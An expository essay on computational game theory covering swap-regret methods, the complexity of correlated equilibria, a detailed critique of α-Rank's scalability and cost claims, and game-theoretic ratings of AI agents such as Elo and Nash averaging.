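Swap regret, unlike ordinary regret, includes the gain of a player who quits on hearing "low". It is the most a player could have gained by applying one replacement rule to the whole history, such as "quit whenever I played low, and otherwise change nothing". If every player's swap regret is at most ε per round, the history is an ε-approximate correlated equilibrium.

There are s^s replacement rules, and the logarithm of that number is s ln s. For many years the best methods, such as one that Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour published in 2007, needed on the order of s log s/ε² rounds. This already made the number of lookups polynomial in n and s, but for large s these methods take exponentially more rounds than minimizing ordinary regret does.

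*From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2023) and *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (Peng and Rubinstein, 2023) independently introduced a method that closes this gap for fixed ε. A player runs K copies of an ordinary no-regret method at different speeds and plays the average of their mixes. Copy 1 updates every round and restarts every M rounds, copy 2 updates every M rounds and restarts every M² rounds, and so on up to copy K. The run lasts T = M^K rounds.

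Let Vₖ be the total payoff that a player with perfect foresight could earn by picking the best fixed strategy for each block of M^k rounds.

1. Between restarts, copy k does nearly as well as the best fixed strategy, so it earns at least Vₖ − δT, where δ is its ordinary regret per round.
2. Copy k keeps the same mix for M^(k−1) rounds at a time. A replacement rule only turns that mix into another fixed mix, so it can earn at most Vₖ₋₁.
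3. The swap regret of copy k is therefore at most Vₖ₋₁ − Vₖ + δT. When these bounds are added over all copies, everything cancels except V₀ − V_K, which is at most T, and the K terms δT.

Averaged over the copies, swap regret per round is at most 1/K + δ. M must be about ln s/(2δ²), so the number of rounds is a power of log s, with an exponent that grows like 1/ε. For ten strategies and ε = 0.1, the method needs more than 10^40 rounds however the error is divided between 1/K and δ, while s ln s/ε² is about 2,300. The new method is useful when there are extremely many strategies and a rough approximation is enough. Dagan and colleagues proved that, ignoring logarithmic factors, any method needs either about s/ε² rounds or a number exponential in a power of 1/ε.

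With sampled payoffs, Peng and Rubinstein's version takes n·s lookups times a power of log(ns), while the older methods needed on the order of n·s². For two players and a fixed small ε, this is the first proof that finding an approximate correlated equilibrium takes fewer lookups than finding an approximate Nash equilibrium, which takes on the order of s².

### Games with short descriptions

Learning is slow when many correct digits are needed, since ten times the accuracy takes at least a hundred times as many rounds. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden published a different algorithm in 2008 for games with short descriptions, such as graphical and polymatrix games. It requires that each player's number of strategies be polynomial in the length of the description, and that there be a fast way to compute a player's expected payoff when everyone mixes independently. In a graphical game, computing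 this payoff only requires summing over the neighbours' combinations of strategies.

The linear program for correlated equilibria has s^n unknowns but few constraints, so its dual has few unknowns and s^n constraints. A solution of the dual would assign a non-negative weight to each player's every possible switch from one strategy to another, so that the weighted total of the gains is positive at every profile. That would prove that no correlated equilibrium exists. Since one always does, the dual has no solution, but the algorithm, called "ellipsoid against hope", still applies the ellipsoid method for linear programs to the dual.

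At each step the ellipsoid method proposes a set of weights, and the algorithm has to show that the weighted total of the players' gains from switching strategies isn't positive at every profile. It treats the weights as rates at which each player moves between strategies, and gives each player the mix that these movements leave unchanged. If a driver moves from stop to go at rate 1 and from go to stop at rate 3, this mix is 3/4 stop and 1/4 go, because equal amounts of probability then flow in both directions. The gains in one direction cancel the losses in the other, so the weighted total is zero on average and can't be positive at every profile. After polynomially many such refutations, a small linear program combines the mixes from these steps into a correlated equilibrium.

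Noah Stein, Pablo Parrilo and Asuman Ozdaglar showed in *Exchangeable equilibria contradict exactness of the Papadimitriou-Roughgarden algorithm* (2010) that the algorithm's output is not always exact. The refutations don't rule out solutions with enormous weights, so the combined mix may violate the constraints slightly. Their corrected theorem guarantees an ε-approximate correlated equilibrium in time polynomial in the description length and log(1/ε), so each extra digit of accuracy adds little work. Albert Jiang and Kevin Leyton-Brown gave an exact version in *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games* (2010). It refutes each proposal with a single profile instead of a set of mixes, and its output mixes only polynomially many profiles.

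These algorithms return whichever correlated equilibrium they reach. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) notes that finding the coarse correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard for graphical, polymatrix and congestion games, among others. An algorithm for this problem would reveal whether some profile gives every player their highest possible payoff at once, which Papadimitriou and Roughgarden had proved NP-hard to decide.

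### Games played in stages

Coarse correlated equilibria remain easy to approximate in games played in stages because counterfactual regret minimization keeps regret low over all of a player's exponentially many plans. Full correlated equilibria are harder to approximate because the mediator tells each player their whole plan at the start, and players can use the advice about later moves to decide whether to deviate earlier.

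An example in *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* amounts to adding a stage to the restaurant game. Alice first chooses between staying home, which gives her 5/4, and going out, where she and Bob pick restaurants. A coin toss between both going Italian and both going Thai gives Alice 3/2 on average, which is more than she gets at home. But if the mediator tells her the whole plan in advance, she will stay home whenever it says Thai, because Thai gives her only 1. If the mediator names the restaurant only after she has gone out, she no longer has a reason to stay home. This step-by-step version is the extensive-form correlated equilibrium, and Wan Huang and Bernhard von Stengel gave a polynomial-time algorithm for it in 2008.

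The paper's own algorithm handles full plans in games where everyone always sees the current state. At each stage, it uses only equilibria in which a player expects the same payoff whatever the recommendation, so players gain nothing from learning recommendations in advance. For a fixed number of players, its running time is polynomial in 1/ε and the size of the game, but the exponent grows with the number of players. With many players, the problem is PPAD-hard if the recommendations at different states must be independent.

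For games with hidden information, the results depend on which equilibrium is wanted.

| Task, when the mediator reveals full plans | Complexity |
| --- | --- |
| Find one, for a fixed error ε | Polynomial time |
| Find an exact one | In PPAD; hardness is open |
| Find an exact one with a specific quadratic limit on the number of profiles, two players | PPAD-complete |
| Decide whether one has a total payoff above a threshold, many players | EXPTIME-complete |

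The first row follows from the 2023 swap-regret methods, and learning can't go much further. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* that a learner in a staged game can need exponentially many rounds to push swap regret below a fixed power of 1/d, where d measures the size of the player's decision problem. This bound applies only to what a learner can guarantee against an adversary, so other kinds of algorithm might still be fast.

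The next two rows come from *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (2026) by Cheval, Horn and colleagues, who derived the results with GPT-6.2 Astra. They start from an approximate Nash equilibrium and prove that reweighting a limited number of its profiles gives an exact correlated equilibrium. A tree with 100 leaves needs at most 9,901 profiles.

The hardness proof uses a public coin to decide whether the players play a given two-player game or a matching game with m labels, in which one player wants the labels to match and the other wants them to differ. At equilibrium, neither player's advice can reveal anything about the other's label, so the equilibrium needs at least m² profiles. The limit on the number of profiles is barely higher than m², which leaves almost no room to correlate the moves in the given game. Those moves must therefore be nearly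 independent and form an approximate Nash equilibrium, which is PPAD-hard to find. The proof doesn't work for larger limits.

The last row reverses the usual order in payoff tables, where the best correlated equilibrium is easier to find than the best Nash equilibrium. In staged games with many players, Cheval and colleagues proved that the threshold question is PSPACE-hard for correlated equilibria, while for Nash equilibria it lies within PSPACE. Florian Horn then raised the lower bound to EXPTIME-hardness, which rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without any unproved assumption.

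### What the easier answer is worth

While the players are learning, their shared history correlates their actions, so they need no mediator. To play the correlated equilibrium afterwards, they need a device that draws a profile of actions and tells each player only their own part. If they instead drew a past round in public, everyone would see the whole profile, and some player could gain by deviating unless that profile was itself a Nash equilibrium. Traffic lights can signal in public only because both of their profiles, in which one driver goes and the other stops, are Nash equilibria.

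A coarse correlated equilibrium can also include strategies that no sensible player would choose. In the example with quit, high and low, each player plays low half the time, although quitting never gives a lower payoff than low and usually gives a higher one. If each player received 2.1 instead of 2 when both quit, quitting would be strictly better than low against every choice, and the mediator's coin toss would still be a coarse correlated equilibrium. A full correlated equilibrium never recommends a strictly dominated strategy, because a player who received that recommendation would do better by switching.

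There are also many more equilibria to choose from. A light that shows red to both drivers 5/7 of the time, and green to each of them alone 1/7 of the time, is a correlated equilibrium too, but it gives each driver an expected payoff of only 1/7. Computing one correlated equilibrium is therefore weak evidence about how people will play, and anyone who uses these equilibria to rate AI agents still has to choose among them. The choice sometimes matters less. Roughgarden describes a standard way to prove that even the worst pure Nash equilibrium achieves some fraction of the best possible total payoff, and any guarantee proved this way also holds for every coarse correlated equilibrium.

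### Back to Nash in two-player zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, computing a coarse correlated equilibrium, the easier concept, also gives a Nash equilibrium. Let u be the row player's expected payoff in any coarse correlated equilibrium, and let x̄ and ȳ be the row and column players' marginal strategies. No fixed row gives the row player more than u against ȳ, so max(Aȳ) ≤ u. No fixed column gives the row player less than u against x̄, so min(Aᵀx̄) ≥ u. The duality gap of x̄ and ȳ is therefore at most zero, so they form a Nash equilibrium and u is the value of the game. For an ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, the gap is at most 2ε.

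Only each player's action frequencies have to match a Nash equilibrium. In the running example, suppose the mediator always gives both players the same advice, which is rock with probability 1/4, paper with probability 1/2 and scissors with probability 1/4. Both players have an expected payoff of zero, and no fixed strategy does better, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But it is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player who hears "rock" knows that the opponent will play rock too, and would switch to paper.

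Correlation doesn't make the equilibrium simpler to write down either. *Settling the Support Complexity of Correlated Equilibria* (Soleymani, Jaillet and colleagues, 2026) proves, using zero-sum games with random payoffs of 1 and −1, that an ε-approximate correlated equilibrium must in the worst case mix on the order of log² s/ε⁴ profiles, provided that ε isn't too small relative to s. Two players can reach the same number of profiles by independently mixing about log s/ε² strategies each. An approximate coarse correlated equilibrium needs only about log s/ε² profiles in all.

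The proof of the collapse extends to zero-sum polymatrix games, where a player's payoff from a fixed strategy depends only on each neighbour's own frequencies, but not to all three-player zero-sum games. For example, adding a dummy third player, as in the stag hunt, makes the crossing game zero-sum. The traffic light is still a correlated equilibrium, but drivers who independently went half the time would crash in a quarter of their meetings.

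## Is α-Rank tractable in the number of players?

A game can have many correlated equilibria, and its Nash equilibria can be numerous and hard to compute, so neither gives an obvious way to rank AI agents. *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) proposed ranking them by a simulated evolutionary process. The process has exactly one long-run outcome in every game, which can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. Critics soon objected that the table grows exponentially with the number of players.

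### How one strategy replaces another

α-Rank gives each player a population of m individuals who all play the same strategy. Occasionally one individual switches at random to another strategy. Individuals then copy one another, and strategies with higher payoffs tend to spread. The random switches are so rare that a new strategy either takes over its population or dies out before the next one appears. At almost every moment each population therefore plays a single strategy, and the state of the whole process is a profile.

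Let Δ be how much more the new strategy earns than the old one against the strategies of the other populations. At each step, two random individuals from the population compare payoffs, and the first copies the second with probability 1/(1 + e^(−α · d)), where d is the second's payoff minus the first's. The number α, called the ranking intensity, sets how strongly payoffs matter. The new strategy loses a member e^(−αΔ) times as often as it gains one, so its numbers follow a random walk with a constant bias. The probability that a single newcomer ends up taking over the population is

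ρ(Δ) = (1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−mαΔ)),

or 1/m if Δ = 0. With m = 50 and α = 0.1, a newcomer that earns 2 more than the old strategy takes over with probability 0.18, and one that earns 2 less with probability 0.00001.

This defines a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its current one. With n players and s strategies each, there are n(s − 1) ways to change one player's strategy. The chain picks one at random, makes the change with probability ρ(Δ) and otherwise stays where it is. Since ρ is never zero, the chain can reach any profile from any other. In the long run it therefore spends a fixed share of its time at each profile, wherever it starts. These shares are called the stationary distribution.

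The full method has four steps:

1. Fill in the payoff table, from existing results or by simulating games.
2. Compute the chain's transition probabilities. Repeat with larger and larger α until the ranking stops changing.
3. Solve for the stationary distribution, which is the only distribution that a step of the chain leaves unchanged.
4. Rank the profiles by their shares.

### The running example

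When two players have the same role, Omidshafiei and colleagues use a single population whose members play one another, so the state is one strategy instead of a profile. In the running example, a paper player among rock players earns 1 against them while they earn −1 against paper, so Δ = 2. Scissors has the same advantage over paper, but rock's advantage over scissors is 4. These are the shares with m = 50.

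| α | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.401 | 0.358 | 0.241 |
| 0.1 | 0.392 | 0.392 | 0.216 |
| 1 | 0.347 | 0.347 | 0.306 |
| 5 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| *Nash equilibrium* | *0.25* | *0.5* | *0.25* |

At α = 0.1, scissors has the smallest share because rock displaces it fastest. At α = 5, every newcomer with an advantage is almost certain to take over, whether the advantage is 2 or 4. The population then moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, spending the same time at each, so α-Rank ranks all three equally. With a separate population for each player, the chain has nine profiles, each with a share of 1/9, so the strategies again tie.

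Omidshafiei and colleagues found the same result in another biased version of the game, where the Nash equilibrium is 1/16, 5/8 and 5/16. They don't regard the difference as an error. Unlike Nash equilibrium, which prescribes how players should mix, α-Rank is meant to describe which strategies survive. A player who mixed according to the ranking would lose 1/3 per game to an opponent who always played rock.

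### What the chain finds when α is large

At large α, players in the chain almost never switch to a strategy that lowers their own payoff. The chain therefore ends up in a sink component, a set of profiles that can all reach one another through switches that don't hurt the player making them, and that no such switch leaves. If a sink component contains only one profile, that profile is a pure Nash equilibrium.

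The restaurant game has two sink components, both friends at the Italian restaurant and both at the Thai. If α were infinite, the chain would stay at whichever it reached first, and the ranking would depend on where it started. A finite α lets the chain move between them, and by symmetry each gets a share of 1/2. But these moves can be extremely rare. With m = 50 and α = 1, a change that lowers a player's payoff by 1 succeeds with probability 3 × 10^(−22), which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds away when adding it to 1. So α has to be large enough for the ranking to settle but small enough for the chain to stay connected.

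In Shapley's game, fictitious play cycles forever through six of the nine profiles. With m = 50 and a large α, α-Rank gives each of these six a share of about 16.5% and the other three about 1% in total, whereas the only Nash equilibrium gives all nine the same probability. α-Rank picks out the profiles that learning players keep visiting. Omidshafiei and colleagues justify α-Rank with a theorem about the replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. They prove that every stable long-run set of these dynamics contains at least one sink component. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) strengthens this connection by proving that any sink component that is a cycle attracts the replicator dynamics, whatever the sizes of the payoffs.

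### What the α-Rank paper claimed

In their abstract, Omidshafiei and colleagues claim that α-Rank "scales tractably in the number of agents" and that it runs in "polynomial time with respect to the total number of pure strategy profiles". The second claim is correct, because the stationary distribution solves a linear system with one unknown per profile, and solving that system takes time of order (s^n)³.

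The first claim depends on the word "agents". In their terminology, agents are the strategies under evaluation, such as versions of AlphaGo, and players are the participants in the game. If the number of players is fixed, s^n is a fixed power of s, so the method does scale tractably in the number of agents. But in the same sentence they claim that it scales tractably "in the type of interactions (beyond dyadic)", which means games with more than two players. After the complexity result, they call the method tractable because it is polynomial in "the total number of pure strategies", omitting the word "profiles". With 20 players and eight strategies each, there are 160 strategies and about 10^18 profiles.

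Their experiments involved few players.

| Game | Players | Agents per player | States in the chain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go (versions of AlphaGo) | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Chess (AlphaZero at different stages of training) | 2 | 56 | 56 |
| Simulated soccer | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Leduc poker | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Kuhn poker | 3 | 4 | 64 |
| Kuhn poker | 4 | 4 | 256 |

The first three games use a single population. In chess, the most trained version of AlphaZero came first with a share of 0.39, and a version from 86% of the way through training came fifth, ahead of several later versions. These results support the claim about agents. The four-player poker game is too small to test how the method scales with the number of players.

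### α-Rank inside PSRO

In *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning*, Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019) extended the claim to training. They used α-Rank as the meta-solver in PSRO, which repeatedly trains new agents against a mix of the old ones. They describe α-Rank as "tractable to compute in general-sum, many-player settings" and conclude that their variants of PSRO "scale effortlessly" to such games. They argue that α-Rank requires only solving a linear system and avoids having to choose among equilibria.

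Muller and colleagues show that replacing only the meta-solver is not enough, using a symmetric zero-sum game in which strategy X beats every other strategy by a small margin. The table gives the payoffs to the row player, with numbers in place of their symbols.

| | A | B | C | D | X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A** | 0 | −10 | 1 | 10 | −0.1 |
| **B** | 10 | 0 | −100 | 1 | −0.1 |
| **C** | −1 | 100 | 0 | −10 | −0.1 |
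| **D** | −10 | −1 | 10 | 0 | −0.1 |
| **X** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

On the full game, α-Rank puts all the weight on X. Suppose the loop starts with C alone. The best response to C is D, the best response to D is A, and the best response to A is B. On these four, α-Rank gives A, B, C and D weights of 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. (The paper gives 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which leaves out B's win over D, but the outcome is the same.) The best response to this mix is C, which earns 38.7 because of its huge win over B, while X earns 0.1. C is already on the list, so the loop stops without finding X.

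The problem is that α-Rank at large α depends only on who beats whom, while an ordinary best response also depends on the margin. Muller and colleagues therefore train each new agent to maximise the total weight of the opponents it beats. X beats all four and scores 1, while B and C, the next best, each score 0.4. With this preference-based response, the loop always finds at least part of the sink component in symmetric two-player games. In games with a separate population for each player, it can still get trapped, but it finds a complete sink component if each response must be a new strategy that beats something. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises payoffs, so it can train such an agent directly only in some games, such as those where every result is a win or a loss.

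They tested preference-based and ordinary best responses on random games with up to five players and 30 strategies each, the largest of which had 24.3 million profiles. The preference-based response consistently found more of the profiles to which α-Rank gives weight. In two-player Kuhn poker, PSRO with α-Rank and ordinary best responses approached equilibrium about as fast as PSRO with an exact Nash solver. In three-player Leduc poker, it approached equilibrium faster than PSRO with the other solvers tested, though no exact Nash solver was available for comparison. α-Rank also has a practical advantage over simulated learning dynamics, which may never settle and require tuning several settings.

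These results do not show that α-Rank scales easily with the number of players. If five players each have 30 trained agents, the linear system has 24.3 million unknowns and about 3.5 billion non-zero coefficients. Estimating the payoff table with 2,500 simulated games per profile would take about 61 billion games. The random games needed no simulation because a random number generator supplied their payoffs.

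### What is the input?

Yang, Tutunov and colleagues (2019), in *α^α-Rank*, argued that the claim that α-Rank is tractable was unfounded. They take the input to be n lists of s strategies, which has length n · s. Since the chain has s^n states, any method that builds it takes time exponential in the number of players. Yang and colleagues discussed this with the creators of α-Rank, who replied that the input is the payoff table. According to Yang and colleagues, the creators also promised to clarify the claims in later papers.

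Yang and colleagues compare this reply to a trick with the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities and is NP-hard. If each possible round trip is called a "meta-city", the shortest route can be found in time linear in the number of meta-cities, because an algorithm can check them one by one. But 20 cities have about 6 × 10^16 round trips, so this is not a tractable solution.

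The analogy holds for some games but not others. The length of every round trip follows from 190 distances between pairs of cities, so the list of trips adds no information. In an arbitrary game, no payoff follows from the others, so the shortest complete description is the table itself. Complexity theorists use the table as the input for the same reason when they prove that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete. Omidshafiei and colleagues use the same input for α-Rank, so their comparison with Nash equilibrium is fair. But correlated equilibria can also be computed in time polynomial in the size of the table, so this distinguishes α-Rank less than it seems to.

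An empirical game is more like the travelling salesman problem, where the distances between cities determine the length of every tour but the lengths still have to be computed. The n · s trained agents and the program that runs the games determine every payoff, but researchers still have to compute the table. Yang and colleagues are right on this point, because someone deciding whether to rank agents in a 20-player game needs to know how much computation the whole process takes, including filling in the table.

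With two players, the choice of input makes no difference as long as looking up a payoff takes polynomial time, so this objection does not apply to the running times of the fast algorithms for two-player zero-sum games. Yang and colleagues similarly remark in a footnote that nobody claims polynomial time in the number of players for zero-sum games. That is true of zero-sum games in general, but not of zero-sum polymatrix games, where one linear program of size polynomial in n finds an equilibrium.

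### Is α-Rank NP-hard?

Yang and colleagues also conjecture that α-Rank is NP-hard if the input is the n lists. They reason that checking whether a given profile ranks first seems to require the whole chain, which takes exponential time. Slow checking might put the problem outside NP, but it wouldn't show that every problem in NP can be reduced to it, which is what NP-hardness requires. They also didn't prove that checking has to be slow. The problem isn't fully defined without a source of payoffs, because two games with the same lists can have different rankings.

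Adding a way to look up payoffs fixes the definition, and a simple example proves that α-Rank then takes exponential time in the worst case. Suppose 20 players have eight strategies each, and every player receives 1 at one secret profile and 0 at all others. The formula for ρ implies that ρ(Δ)/ρ(−Δ) = e^((m − 1)αΔ). With m = 50 and α = 1, the chain therefore spends e^49 (about 2 × 10^21) times as long at the secret profile as at any other. There are only about 10^18 others, so the secret profile gets more than 99.9% of the weight. But an algorithm that looks up payoffs gets only zeros until it looks up that profile, so on average it has to look up about half of all profiles.

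Finding a Nash equilibrium in the same game is trivial, because at almost every profile no single player can reach the secret profile by changing strategy, so nobody can gain. α-Rank is easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium from a complete payoff table, but it can be far harder when the algorithm has to look up payoffs. In other games the Nash equilibrium is harder to find, since some games also require exponentially many lookups to find one.

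*Swim till You Sink* (2024), which two of α-Rank's creators, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, helped to write, studies the closely related problem of finding all of a game's sink components. It shows that an algorithm can do this in time nearly linear in the size of the payoff table. In graphical games, which have short descriptions, the same task is PSPACE-complete and therefore NP-hard. These results support both sides of the dispute, because the problem's difficulty depends on whether the input is the payoff table or a short description. They concern sink components, not α-Rank's exact weights, so they don't settle the conjecture as Yang and colleagues state it.

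### Checking the price tags

Yang and colleagues also tried to settle the question by estimating the cost in dollars. They assume that the payoff table is free and count the arithmetic needed to build the chain, which they put at 10 · s^n · n · (s − 1) operations. They conclude that 20 players with eight strategies each would require "about one trillion dollars" on rented Nvidia K80 graphics processors at $0.90 an hour.

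The paper's own formula gives a much smaller number. For 20 players it gives 1.6 × 10^21 operations. A K80 performs about 5.6 trillion operations per second, so the work takes 80,000 hours and costs about $72,000. (The paper prints the speed as 5.6 billion operations per second, but even at that speed the cost would be $72 million.) The table applies the formula to other numbers of players, again with eight strategies each.

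| Players | Profiles | Non-zero entries in the chain | Cost of building the chain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 32,768 | 1.2 million | Negligible |
| 10 | 1.1 × 10^9 | 7.6 × 10^10 | Less than a cent |
| 15 | 3.5 × 10^13 | 3.7 × 10^15 | $1.65 |
| 20 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 1.6 × 10^20 | $72,000 |
| 28 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^27 | $1.7 trillion |

The cost passes a trillion dollars at 28 players, but storage becomes the limit long before that. At eight bytes per number, the chain's non-zero entries for 20 players would take up 1.3 billion terabytes and cost $13 billion to store, even at $10 per terabyte. An algorithm could avoid storing the chain by recomputing entries from the payoff table, but that table has 2.3 × 10^19 numbers. The ranking alone, with one number per profile, would fill about 9 million terabytes. So the conclusion that α-Rank can't handle 20 players with eight strategies each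 still holds, although the stated price is wrong by a factor of more than ten million.

A second set of figures is meant to show the cost of obtaining the payoffs. For the Go experiment, Yang and colleagues list 1.9 million days on one K80 and a cost of $207 million. At $0.90 an hour, that time would cost $41 million. The printed total implies about $4.50 an hour, and the implied rate varies by row, from about $2.40 for simulated soccer to $7.80 for AlphaStar.

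More importantly, most of these figures measure the cost of training the agents, when they should measure the cost of playing them against one another. Yang and colleagues counted operations for both forward and backward passes through the neural networks, although backward passes occur only in training, and looked up how many processors had trained each system and for how long. The multipliers also reflect training. The heading describes the cost of one profile times the number of profiles, but the Go row multiplies by seven, the number of agents, and the chess row multiplies by one, because all 56 versions of AlphaZero came from a single training run.

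Omidshafiei and colleagues didn't pay these costs, since they took the Go and soccer results from earlier publications. Training costs also grow with the number of agents, which is at most n · s, so they aren't evidence that the cost is exponential in the number of players. The number of games to simulate does grow exponentially. At 2,500 games per profile, ten players with eight strategies each would need 2.7 trillion games, even though building the chain from the finished table costs less than a cent.

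### Yang and colleagues' alternative

Their own method, α^α-Rank, searches for the stationary distribution iteratively, starting with equal weights on all profiles. At each iteration it picks one profile at random, computes the chain's transitions into it, and adjusts the weights to reduce how much a step of the chain would change that profile's weight. It never has to store the whole chain, because a profile has at most n(s − 1) neighbours.

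Yang and colleagues claimed in an early version of their paper that the method's time and memory were linear in the number of players. But the method still stores one weight for every strategy profile, and a term that keeps the weights positive changes all of them at every iteration. With 20 players and eight strategies each, there are about 10^18 weights. In the final version, they write that they make no theoretical contribution to reducing the running time.

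Yang and colleagues avoid the full list of weights by combining α-Rank with double oracle, in a method called α^α-Oracle. In each round, the players add their best responses to the top-ranked profile of the restricted game instead of to its equilibrium. As in ordinary double oracle, the lists may grow until they include every strategy, and the paper leaves the question of convergence to future work. In the game with strategy X, a run can stop without finding X. If the list is A, B, C and D, the top-ranked strategy is B, and the best response to B is C, which is already on the list. The algorithm runs several times from random starting lists, so another run may still find X.

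In experiments, α^α-Rank matched the published α-Rank results on three small two-player games. On random matrices it was up to 1,000 times as fast as the standard implementation, and it used half the memory for a chain with 10,000 states. However, it stopped once the size of the gradient fell below 0.01. With 10,000 states, the weights start out equal, at about 0.0001 each. In a chain built like α-Rank's, the gradient at these weights is already below 0.0003, so the algorithm can meet this test without finding the answer. The speed-up is therefore little evidence of how long α^α-Rank would take to reach the same accuracy as the standard implementation.

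The next experiment simulated five cars on a highway, each with a choice of five driving styles from rational to dangerous. Yang and colleagues knew in advance that the best profile was five rational drivers. They averaged rewards over 200 test drives and ran their two methods from 1,000 random seeds, and both methods found that profile. They acknowledge that the original α-Rank could have solved this game too, since it has only 3,125 profiles.

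The largest test has 33 million profiles. It uses the Ising model, a physics model of a magnet in which each of 25 atoms on a five-by-five grid points up or down. Each atom is a player with two strategies, and its payoff is higher when it points the same way as the others. The atoms line up at low temperatures, and this order breaks down above a certain temperature. Yang and colleagues found that α^α-Oracle's top-ranked profile and the results of a standard sampling method both showed this change at the same temperature.

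They describe this game as out of reach for existing methods. But its chain's transition matrix has only about 870 million non-zero entries, which take up 7 gigabytes and fit in an ordinary computer's memory. The test also requires much less than ranking 33 million profiles, since α^α-Oracle returns only one.

The magnet's payoffs also have a very short description, a formula with 26 constants. The magnet is a potential game, so the ratio of ρ(Δ) to ρ(−Δ) determines the relative weight α-Rank gives two profiles, and there is no need to solve the chain. The standard sampling method that Yang and colleagues used for comparison works from ratios of the same kind. No such formula is available for an empirical game with 25 players and two agents each, so researchers would have to estimate 839 million payoffs from simulated games before computing the ranking.

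## What can a ranking of many AI agents claim?

α-Rank is one of several ways to turn an empirical game into a ranking. Most leaderboards use something simpler, either an average score or an Elo rating, a system from chess that sums up each competitor's strength in one number. Both are cheap even with hundreds of agents, but an agent's position can depend on which other agents and tasks happen to be in the comparison. Game theory offers ratings without this weakness. They need more of the payoff table, and with many players that table is the main cost.

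### Cycles and copies

Elo predicts that agent i beats agent j with probability 1/(1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400)), where rᵢ and rⱼ are their ratings. A 200-point lead gives a predicted 76% chance of winning.

Suppose agent A beats B in 99% of matches, B beats C in 99%, and C beats A in 99%. If every pair plays equally often, each agent wins half of its matches, and all three get the same rating. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) then add a second copy of C. The two copies are evenly matched, and the other results stay the same.

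| Agent | Win rate before | Win rate after | Elo after, relative to C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | 34% | −90 |
| B | 50% | 66% | +90 |
| C | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Copy of C | | 50% | 0 |

B now leads because it usually beats both copies of C, while A usually loses to them. Elo gives B a 74% chance of beating A, although A wins 99% of their matches. With ten copies of C, Elo would put B's chance at almost 99%. Elo ratings are fitted so that each agent's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, so in a complete tournament they depend on how many matches an agent wins and not on which opponents it beats.

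Cycles also occur in practice. Balduzzi and colleagues found one among three Go programs: a version of AlphaGo with a value network, a version with a policy network, and an older program called Zen. The value version beat the policy version in 70% of games, the policy version always beat Zen, and Zen beat the value version in 60%. Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. An extension of Elo that gives each agent extra numbers to describe its place in such cycles predicted all three favourites correctly, but it doesn't rank the agents, because each has several numbers instead of one.

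### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues' own rating, Nash averaging, treats the results as a two-player zero-sum game in which each player picks an agent.

1. Convert each win probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A 99% chance becomes 4.6, a 50% chance 0 and a 1% chance −4.6.
2. Find the equilibrium of the game with these payoffs. If there are several, take the one with maximum entropy, which spreads the probability as evenly as possible.
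3. Rate each agent by its expected payoff against that mix.

With A, B and C, the equilibrium gives each agent a weight of 1/3, and every rating is zero. Adding a second copy of C changes the weights to 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and every rating is still zero. The two copies split the weight C had alone, so nobody gains from entering the same agent twice.

The method works because in a two-player zero-sum game, any average of two equilibria is also an equilibrium, and entropy has a single maximum on a set with this property. General-sum games have no such guarantee. In the restaurant game, if Bob plays the Italian equilibrium, Italian gives Alice 2 and Thai gives her 0. If he plays the Thai equilibrium, Italian gives her 0 and Thai gives her 1. At the mixed equilibrium, both give her 2/3. Whether Italian rates above, below or level with Thai for Alice therefore depends on which equilibrium the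 rating uses.

The input is a table of s² results for s agents, and linear programming finds an equilibrium in time polynomial in s. The game has two players however many agents are ranked. If every entry is off by at most ε, the computed mix is still an ε-approximate equilibrium of the true game, but even a small error can change the ratings a lot. Suppose agent 1 beats agent 2 in 82% of matches, agent 2 beats agent 3 in 82%, and agents 1 and 3 are exactly even. The equilibrium mix is half agent 1 and half agent 3, and all three agents have a rating of zero. If agent 1 instead wins 50.1% of its matches against agent 3, all the weight moves to agent 1, and agent 2 drops to a distant last place.

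Balduzzi and colleagues also applied the method to 20 agents, one of them a human, on 54 Atari games. One player picked an agent and the other picked the game on which that agent would do worst. The human tied for first place, which suggested that the usual average favoured games at which the programs were good. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects to this "adversarial task selection" because the equilibrium can ignore most tasks. It proposes voting instead, with each task as a voter that ranks the agents.

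The disagreement is partly about how to interpret repeated tasks. If someone has padded a benchmark with near-identical questions, the copies should count once. But if many users really ask similar questions, the number of those questions is evidence of demand, and Nash averaging discards it.

### Ratings for many players

Coarse correlated equilibria avoid part of the problem with general-sum games. They are the solutions of a linear program, so any weighted average of two equilibria is also an equilibrium, and maximum entropy again picks exactly one. *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (Marris, Lanctot and colleagues, 2022) uses this to define a payoff rating, which is a player's expected payoff when the mediator recommends a given strategy. In two-player zero-sum games, this rating equals the one from Nash averaging.

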